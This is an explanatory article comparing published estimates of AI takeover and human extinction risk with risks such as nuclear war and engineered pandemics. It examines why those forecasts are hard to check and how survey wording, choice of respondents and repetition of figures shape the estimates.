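Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die", but that would still be far short of extinction. If a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 12.5% chance of extinction.

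Christiano later said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, whereas Ord's 10% was for a whole century. The hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month influenced Christiano's view. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

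Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, but according to Axios, he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

The table puts these estimates side by side. Figures for groups are medians.

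| Who was asked | Event | Period | AI | Other threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | Engineered pandemics 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1%, climate change 0.1%, natural pandemics 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | Nuclear war 0.074%, engineered diseases 0.01% |
| Experts on each threat, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 3% | Nuclear war 0.55% |
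| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% | Not asked |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next 10 years | Over 10% | None given |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% | None given |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Next 3 years, at full speed | About 50% | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom", which people define differently | None stated | 10% to 20% | None given |

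### Nobody can check the forecasts

A weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain can be tested over hundreds of days. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to mark the forecasts. Survival would reveal very little either. Suppose someone thinks at first that the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are equally likely to be the right figure for AI. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, the chance that the superforecasters were right rises only to:

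0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%

### The wording changes the answers

The institute also asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

Grace doubts that this undermines the survey of AI researchers. She notes that the effect has turned up only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who haven't. An employee of the institute also expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public. That is plausible, but the effect on the public is large enough to justify testing experts and superforecasters too.

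The researchers' answers did shift with another change in wording. The survey randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. The median probability of human extinction or disempowerment was 5% when the question covered any future AI advance, but 10% when it mentioned only "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so the second probability should be no higher than the first.

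### The answers depend on who is asked

At a public Harvard event about the danger from AI, the typical audience member put the risk at about 50%, ten times the researchers' median on a nearly identical question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend.

The tournament may have a milder version of this problem. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange possibilities.

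Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of those invited took part, and if many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey would exaggerate researchers' concern.

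Grace answers part of this objection well. The invitation did not mention risk, and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. The median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little thought, so people already worried about AI did not produce the result. Even if every researcher who did not respond thought the risk was zero, around 1,400 of the roughly 20,000 invited would still have put it at 5% or more.

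Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that didn't mention extinction and let researchers say in their own words what worried them. Just 3% brought up an apocalypse. The response rate was 4%. Even if the result is representative, it doesn't contradict the 5% median, because people who think extinction has a 1 in 20 chance may still worry more about misinformation or job losses, which they can already see happening.

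Estimates can also spread by repetition. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published polls. People who read the same polls may do this too, so ten similar estimates can contain much less information than ten independent ones.

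### What nearly all the rankings agree on

These objections cast more doubt on the numbers than on the ranking of the threats. If the question format or the forecasters' general skepticism about disasters lowers the estimates, it probably lowers them for every threat.

Nearly everyone who has compared the threats considers human-made ones more likely than natural ones to cause extinction. Humanity's long survival supports this independently of opinion, because a natural extinction risk above roughly 1 in 870 per century would have given us less than a 10% chance of surviving this long. Climate change ranks low as a direct cause of extinction, even in studies that expect it to do enormous harm.

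AI comes first in Ord's list and in the forecasts of both groups in the tournament, and the Lancet Commission puts it in the top tier with other threats. These sources are not independent, so their agreement counts for less. The commission took its odds from the tournament, and Ord helped found the effective altruism movement, to which many of the tournament's experts had links. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disagrees with the ranking and thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one.

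There is also less agreement about misaligned AI than about AI in general. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate is for misaligned AI, the commission's warning is about human misuse, and the tournament's forecasts were for extinction by AI of any kind. Someone could accept that AI is the greatest danger and still think that human misuse of it is more likely to cause extinction than misalignment.

The order of the threats below AI is much less certain. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction. The categories also overlap. If an AI helped someone create a disease that killed everyone, one forecaster might count it as extinction by AI and another as extinction by an engineered pandemic.
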